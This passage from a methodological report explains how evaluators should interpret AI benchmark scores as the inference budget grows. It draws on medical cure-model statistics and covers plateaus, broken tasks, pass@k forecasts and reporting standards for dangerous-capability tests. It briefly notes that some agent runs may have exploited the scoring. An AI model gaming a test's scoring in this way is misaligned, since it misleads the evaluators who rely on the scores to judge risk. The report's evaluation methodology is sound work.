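In an AI test, $1-p$ is the share of runs that would not succeed at any budget, and it sets the height of the plateau. Among the other runs, $S_u(t)$ is the share still unsolved at budget $t$.

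According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a cure model can work only if the study lasts long enough for essentially all the patients who will relapse to have done so. If the study is too short, the data cannot distinguish a cured patient from one who will relapse later, whatever model the researchers fit. Similarly, a run that is unsolved at the cap may be one that would never succeed or one that needs a larger budget.

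A flat line at the end of a survival curve doesn't guarantee that follow-up was long enough, as *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure models* (2026) points out. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) suggests checking the length of the plateau and the number of censored cases in it. An evaluator can report the same two figures for an AI test. A plateau that covers a tenfold increase in budget, with 200 unsolved runs still going, is much better evidence that the score has stopped rising than one that covers a doubling, with ten runs still going.

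Mudunkotuwa and colleagues demonstrate a formal test on the 261 patients in one arm of a leukaemia trial. The last event (a relapse, a death or a failure of the initial treatment) came on day 1,679, and follow-up continued until day 2,659, so the final 980 days had no events. There were 19 events in the 980 days before the last event, well above the 9.4 needed to reject the idea that follow-up was too short.

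If this test is applied to tokens on a linear scale, it can wrongly indicate a plateau during steady logarithmic growth. In the earlier example, runs first succeeded after 0.4, 0.9, 2, 6, 18 and 45 million tokens, with a cap of 100 million. If two runs succeeded at each point, the last 55 million tokens contain no successes and the equally long stretch before them covers all 12, so the evaluator would conclude that the budget was large enough. On a logarithmic scale, the flat stretch is a factor of 2.2, and the equally long stretch before it contains only the two successes at 45 million, so the test gives no evidence of a plateau. Anyone who adapts the test to AI evaluations should use the logarithm of the budget and check the error rate by simulation. Even in medicine, an older version of the test too often indicates that follow-up was sufficient.

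Another option is to fit a curve that levels off and compare its ceiling with the last observed score. *A parametric framework* applies an equivalent method to patient data. A large gap suggests the study ended too soon. This conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the curve, though, and more data can overturn it. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival could be considerably higher or lower than later ones.

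They also describe a transplant study of 48 patients in which the conclusion depended on the cutoff. The data showed little visible evidence of a cured group with up to 1.6 years of follow-up, but when they cut the data at one year, both the curve and the formal check supported one. They suspect that less consistent reporting after the first year affected the result. An evaluator can run the same check by cutting the data at a half or a tenth of the cap. If the method indicates a plateau there but runs succeeded beyond that point, it is a poor guide to results beyond the cap.

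### Curves for individual tasks

A benchmark's average can be nearly flat while the model is beginning to solve a new task. If one run in 500 succeeds in the last doubling of the budget, the slope is 0.7, below the threshold. But if that run is the first success on its task, the model has solved a task it failed at every smaller budget. An evaluator who reported only the plateau could wrongly list that task as one the model cannot do.

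McFadyen and colleagues warn that benchmark curves can hide large differences between tasks. METR is similarly cautious about summarizing ability by the share of tasks solved. It suggests in its July note that this share could be enough if all tasks are equally valuable, or if every model finds the same tasks hardest. Neither condition is likely to hold when one task is much more dangerous than the rest.

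For each task, the evaluator should list how many runs had succeeded by a tenth of the cap, half the cap and the full cap. Five runs are too few to draw a useful curve for one task, but the list shows which tasks need more runs. The evaluator should do perhaps 20 more full-length runs of any task whose first success came near the cap. A single verified success refutes a prediction that no run would solve the task.

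### Low and high plateaus

When a score levels off at a low value, many tasks remain unsolved, so a larger budget could still have helped. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports such a plateau on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. The researchers combined Model E's runs capped at 2.5 million tokens with others capped at 5 million, simulated a range of limits, and found that a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. Model E had reached the lower limit in 19% of its failed runs under that cap, so too small a budget had seemed a likely explanation for those failures. The researchers suggest the model was spending tokens without getting closer to a solution. The result is weak evidence about budgets far above 5 million tokens.

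A very low score needs another check, because a curve can be flat before it starts to rise. METR notes that returns to spending sometimes follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 1% and each tenfold increase multiplies its score by 1.5. The first three increases add 0.5, 0.75 and 1.1 percentage points. The slope starts below the threshold even though growth never slows. At low scores, the evaluator should therefore report the ratio between scores as well as the difference.

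A score near the maximum can only rise slowly because few points are left to gain. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points, but it cuts the failure rate tenfold. METR suggests measuring reliability as $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so that a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 99% to 99.9%. A plateau near the maximum also provides no evidence about harder tasks, because the benchmark contains too few of them.

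To check whether its task suite was running out of hard tasks, METR built a "composite" agent that performs as well on each task as the best agent tested. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR considered faulty. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, was far below both figures, so the suite could still measure a better model. METR warns that the composite is too optimistic, because it picks the luckiest agent for each task and may include runs that exploited the scoring.

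An evaluator can interpret a plateau by comparing it with the share of tasks that other models have together solved. If a model levels off at 60% but other models have together solved 90%, at least 30% of the tasks are solvable but unsolved by this model. If it also levels off at 90%, the remaining tasks may be too hard for every current model or may be impossible.

Some of the remaining tasks may also be broken. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks in METR's suite raised the time horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, so their comparison barely changed. METR acknowledges that its search was biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs. Tasks that wrongly accept a bad solution would have stayed in the suite, so an evaluator should check a sample of successes too.

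How much broken tasks affect an inability claim depends on the score at which the model levels off. Suppose seven of 100 tasks are broken. A model that levels off at 30 solved tasks has still failed 63 sound ones, and removing the broken tasks raises its score only from 30% to 32%. A model that levels off at 90 has solved 97% of the sound tasks, and the evaluator would have to examine each of the remaining three before claiming that the model cannot do it.

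## What may be claimed from a flat curve and from a rising one

If the curve of score against inference budget is flat over a stated range, and the evaluator has ruled out limits in the harness, the model has reached a ceiling under that protocol. If the curve is still rising at the budget cap, the score there is a lower bound. If a limit cut the runs short, or there were too few runs, the test supports no claim about larger budgets.

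Each claim has to state the conditions under which it holds. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing ways of giving agents a memory, ties each claim about the best method to a specific task, model, budget and estimate of uncertainty. A claim that a model cannot do a task also has to specify the harness and its limits, since either can produce the same low score as a real inability.

### A ceiling under this protocol

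In an invented example, a model makes 20 runs on each of 40 tasks, with a cap of 100 million total tokens. Half of the 800 runs succeed, all within the first 10 million tokens. The evaluator has checked the harness and could write:

> The model succeeded in 50% of runs on these 40 tasks in this harness. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million total tokens added no successes (95% upper limit of 0.4 percentage points). In 390 of the 400 unsolved runs, the model was still working when it reached the cap.

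Readers learn from the last sentence that the flat part of the curve comes from runs that used the budget. If most of the unsolved runs had ended by 30 million tokens, the evaluator should claim a ceiling only up to 30 million.

This wording describes the score, and a claim about particular tasks needs its own sentence. Suppose no run solved 16 of the 40 tasks:

> The model solved none of these 16 tasks in 20 runs per task, each of up to 100 million tokens. Its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 14% per run.

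The second statement is much weaker than the first. If each attempt has a 14% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can know the score to within half a point and still have little evidence about the one dangerous task.

### A lower bound

For a rising curve, the evaluator reports the score at the cap and the slope there:

> The model succeeded in 50% of runs at 100 million total tokens. The score was still rising by 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a larger budget would probably raise it further.

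The slope helps people make decisions. For example, a developer may have promised extra protections once a model reaches 60%. At its current rate, this model would reach 60% after two more tenfold increases in budget, at 10 billion tokens per run. The developer can then ask whether anyone who might misuse the model could pay for that many tokens.

Without the slope and the cap, a low score is easy to misread. "At least 5%" is compatible with a true figure of 90%.

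### No verdict

The flat curve examined earlier, in which full context windows and other limits ended every unsolved run by about 10 million tokens, calls for different wording:

The score was 40% at both 10 million and 100 million tokens, but no unsolved run used more than 10.3 million, so this test provides no evidence about larger budgets.

The same conclusion applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro's flat result on the hacking tasks, where Kassianik and colleagues set the cap too low to learn anything about larger budgets. It also applies when the interval for the slope includes both a plateau and steady growth.

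The successes in such a test still count, so 40% remains a lower bound, but the failures are uninformative. The risk is that someone reports the result as "we found no evidence that the model can do this", which is true but sounds reassuring.

### What a ceiling leaves out

Even a well-supported ceiling applies only to the protocol that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues ask readers to treat weak gains in their study as a property of their protocol, which used a single simple harness. They did not try more elaborate methods, such as branching into several approaches or using a checker to guide the search. They therefore call their results a conservative lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

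Small differences in the information available to an agent can reverse the effect of a larger budget. In a case study from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| Information given to the agent | Effect of a larger budget on the average score |
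|---|---|
| None | Fell from −0.43 to −0.71 |
| "Interface" level | Rose from −0.61 to −0.38 |
| "Protocol" level | No difference |

Without the extra information, the agents seem to have spent the added time pursuing a wrong approach. At the "interface" level, they knew enough to benefit from the added time. At the "protocol" level, every run already matched the reference score. This is only one task, but it shows why an evaluator who has tested only uninformed agents cannot draw conclusions about an attacker who knows the field.

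A score that levels off in one long session may also keep rising if the evaluator divides the budget differently. *When Agents Slow Down* reports that several independent sessions eventually beat one long one. It also reports that the scores of past human contestants on such problems kept rising faster than in proportion to their effort, so the problems themselves do not cause the agents' slowdown.

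Further training is harder to cover because a sweep varies the budget while the model's weights stay fixed, but someone with a copy of the weights can train the model on similar tasks. Evaluators can extend the claim to each of these cases by running more tests on the unsolved tasks.

| To extend the claim to | Test to add at the largest budget | What the test would still leave out |
|---|---|---|
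| Other harnesses | A second harness with different tools and a different way of managing context | Better harnesses that appear later |
| Other ways of splitting the budget | The same total divided among 2, 5 and 10 runs | Schemes in which runs share their findings |
| Better-informed users | A hint, or the first steps of a solution | An expert who guides the model throughout |
| Further training | The same tasks after fine-tuning on similar ones | Longer or better-designed training |

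If the model fails all of these tests, the evaluator can say that it failed in every setup they tried and list the setups. Each failure makes success in an untried setup less likely, but the data cannot show by how much.

### Projecting a rising curve past the cap

If the score is still rising and the evaluator cannot afford a larger cap, they can try to predict the rest of the curve. AISI and Irregular suggest this as one way to estimate the results of long runs from shorter, cheaper ones.

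The evaluator fits at least two kinds of curve to the lower budgets. One keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the budget $B$, and the other levels off at a ceiling $L$:

$$y = a + b\log_{10}B \qquad\qquad y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(\log_{10}B-m)}}$$

In the second formula, $m$ is the midpoint of the rise and $k$ sets its steepness. The evaluator fits both curves without the score at the largest budget tested, then compares each curve's prediction for that budget with the measured score. Only a curve that predicts this score well is worth extending past the cap.

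Here is an invented example with 500 runs, in which the evaluator fits both curves to the first four budgets:

| Budget (total tokens) | Measured score | Log-linear curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 million | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 million | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 30 million | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 100 million (left out of the fit) | 29% | 29% | 28% |
| 1 billion (projected) | not tested | 43% | 31% |

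The standard error of the measured score at 100 million tokens is about two points, so both curves pass. They differ by 12 points at ten times the cap and by 25 at a hundred times. A developer with a 40% threshold would reach opposite conclusions from the two curves, even though they fit the data equally well.

The two curves' predictions at 100 million tokens are less than two points apart, so the evaluator would need thousands of runs at that cap to distinguish them. Letting the existing unsolved runs continue to 300 million tokens would take much less compute. The log-linear curve predicts about 31 further successes in that stretch and the saturating curve about 10, a difference that is easy to detect with 500 runs.

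The check in this example is also too easy, because it tests a prediction over a threefold increase in budget, while the evaluator relies on the curves over a tenfold increase. Holding back the whole stretch from 10 to 100 million tokens would be a fairer test. The curve from long runs has a value at every budget, so the evaluator can take more points below 10 million tokens without doing more runs. But the errors in those points are correlated because they come from the same runs, so an ordinary regression will give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling by task avoids this problem.

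Fitting only log-linear and power-law curves may not be enough. METR describes both as common patterns but adds that there may be no consistent relationship at all. The evaluator should report the whole range of projections from the curves that passed the check and label it a forecast. A projection that stays low under every curve supports a prediction that larger budgets won't help much. It cannot replace testing at those budgets, because a curve fitted to the tasks solved so far contains little information about when the model will begin to solve harder ones.

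### Predicting many attempts from a few

Forecasting is further along for repeated attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, by Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, explains why the usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and $k$, often fails. One reason is that the slowest-falling part of the failure rate may be too small to see at first. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved is

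$$1-\text{pass@}k = \frac{0.99}{k^{0.5}} + \frac{0.01}{k^{0.1}}.$$

After 100 attempts, the second term accounts for only 6% of the unsolved share, so a fitted line follows the first term. After a million attempts, the second term accounts for 72%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, fit it to the number of successes on each task, and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also give each new attempt to the hardest-looking task with the fewest attempts so far, because easy tasks provide little information about pass@k at large $k$. When checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their forecasts were at least as accurate as those from earlier methods at every sampling budget they tried.

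How far to trust the assumed curve is a separate question. Without assuming any curve shape, Singh and Singh calculated every value of the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts that is consistent with the results of a smaller test. The figures below are for Llama 3 models and are calculated as if there were an unlimited number of similar tasks, which removes ordinary sampling noise.

| Benchmark and model | Range compatible with 16 attempts per task | Range compatible with 64 attempts per task | Unsolved share implied by 10,000 attempts |
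|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| MATH, 70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts per task greatly narrows the range. But a real benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and with 128 tasks and 16 attempts each, a conservative interval for the 8B model on MATH typically runs from almost 0% to 42%.

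The beta distribution did badly in the case most like an inability claim. On GSM8K, it predicted that about 0.001% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, roughly 200 times too few. Almost all of the failures came from one problem, which the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the whole benchmark missed this problem. On the other three sets, the forecast put the unsolved share too high.

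Both papers assume that runs are independent and that each task has a fixed success rate. Their methods can therefore predict the results of more runs, but not of longer runs or of runs in which the model learns from earlier failures.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

AISI says it is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, though it lists whether this is possible as an open question. It also wants to establish "minimum informative budgets" by testing whether extra compute still lets a model complete tasks it could not complete before. Below such a budget, an evaluator could not tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it had too little compute.

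Whether reach appears to stop rising will depend on how AISI measures it. Under the two-success rule of McFadyen and colleagues, a task that the model solves one time in five has only a 26% chance of counting as within reach after five runs. Measured reach could therefore level off while the model still occasionally solves new tasks. Any minimum budget would also need rechecking for each new model, since newer models often make better use of large budgets.

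*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can forecast how an agent's run will progress. The forecaster sees the scores from the first 5 to 20% of the budget and predicts the best score at later points. The test compares its error with that of a simple rule that predicts no further improvement. When a run does stop improving, the rule makes no error and the ratio of the two errors is undefined, so the main measure excludes such runs and the paper reports them separately. Anyone who wants to use a forecaster to support a claim that a model cannot do a task should look at those separate results first, because the forecaster must be able to recognise a run that has stopped improving.

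Other tools save money by ending runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains classifiers on past agents' runs to predict, at each step, whether a new agent will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, it stopped about 35% of runs at 95% accuracy and saved roughly a third of the input tokens. Scores shifted by an average of 1.1 percentage points, which is acceptable for a team comparing prompts but nearly four times the 0.3-point gain per doubling of the budget that separates weak growth from continued growth. It could also stop runs that would have recovered late, especially if a new model recovers from mistakes better than the agents in the training data.

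AISI's *Optimal stopping* takes a safer approach by cutting the number of runs instead of their length. Its software, optstop, stops repeating a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57 to 97% of the planned runs. It does not predict results at larger budgets, but the saved compute could be used for runs at those budgets. For an inability claim, the evaluator should base the target precision on the upper limit that the claim requires.

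### What reports leave out

Readers can rarely apply the three verdicts to published scores because the necessary details are missing. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, system cards, company posts and leaderboards for the benchmarks in their main experiment.

| Setting | Sources that did not report it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Cost limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 of 61 (77%) |
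| Token budget | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| Independent runs per task | 34 of 61 (56%) |
| Submissions allowed per run | 28 of 61 (46%) |

Some of these tests may have had no turn or cost limit, but a reader cannot distinguish an absent limit from an unreported one. AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish token, turn, cost and time limits. That would expose a very tight budget, but judging a plateau takes more. A report should state:

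- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the date of the test
- the unit of the budget and how the evaluator counted it, including reread and cached text
- every limit on a run, including turns, time, cost, reply length and individual tool calls, with "none" where there was none
- the harness, its tools and its method of compaction
- the number of tasks, runs per task and submissions per run, and any feedback on answers
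- the score at each budget, with the number of unsolved runs still going
- why the unsolved runs ended, and how many refused the task
- the slope at the cap with its upper confidence limit, and the margin chosen beforehand
- the tasks that no run solved, with any known faults

Most of this is already in the logs. If the tasks are too dangerous to describe, the evaluator can refer to them by number and still publish everything else.

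### What official documents and developers require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on inference budgets. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk. Providers who sign it recognise that risk assessments should take into account "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

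The operative requirement is in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context". Adapting test-time compute is one example, along with tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

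This ties the budget to what an attacker could do, which is the right standard for a safety claim. A developer worried about attackers with $10,000 could hardly justify stopping at $10. But listing test-time compute as an example neither sets a minimum budget nor requires developers to publish a curve.

American guidance is at an earlier stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft meant for voluntary use, and acknowledged that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results or testing agents. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and an example protocol by METR.

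Developers' practice varies. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that one used flexible token limits in its cyber tests and reported pass@5 results in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the survey by McFadyen and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a single setting for TerminalBench: the benchmark's own time limits, with one submission per run and five runs per task, but no stated token budget. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro states none of the six settings for the same benchmark.

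According to METR, OpenAI's May 2026 post on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős shows how the probability of solving it changed with test-time compute. The post is a research announcement about a success, not a system card for a dangerous capability, but a developer that can plot such a curve for a mathematical result could plot one for a cyber test. McFadyen and colleagues also cite Meta's 2026 safety report for its Muse Spark model as evidence that extra inference compute improves results on cyber tasks.

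A single published budget is still useful when other evaluators have measured the curve. Anthropic's release post for Claude Mythos Preview reports a budget of 1 million tokens per task on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues tested six older models on that benchmark, and all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview's published score is therefore best read as a lower bound.
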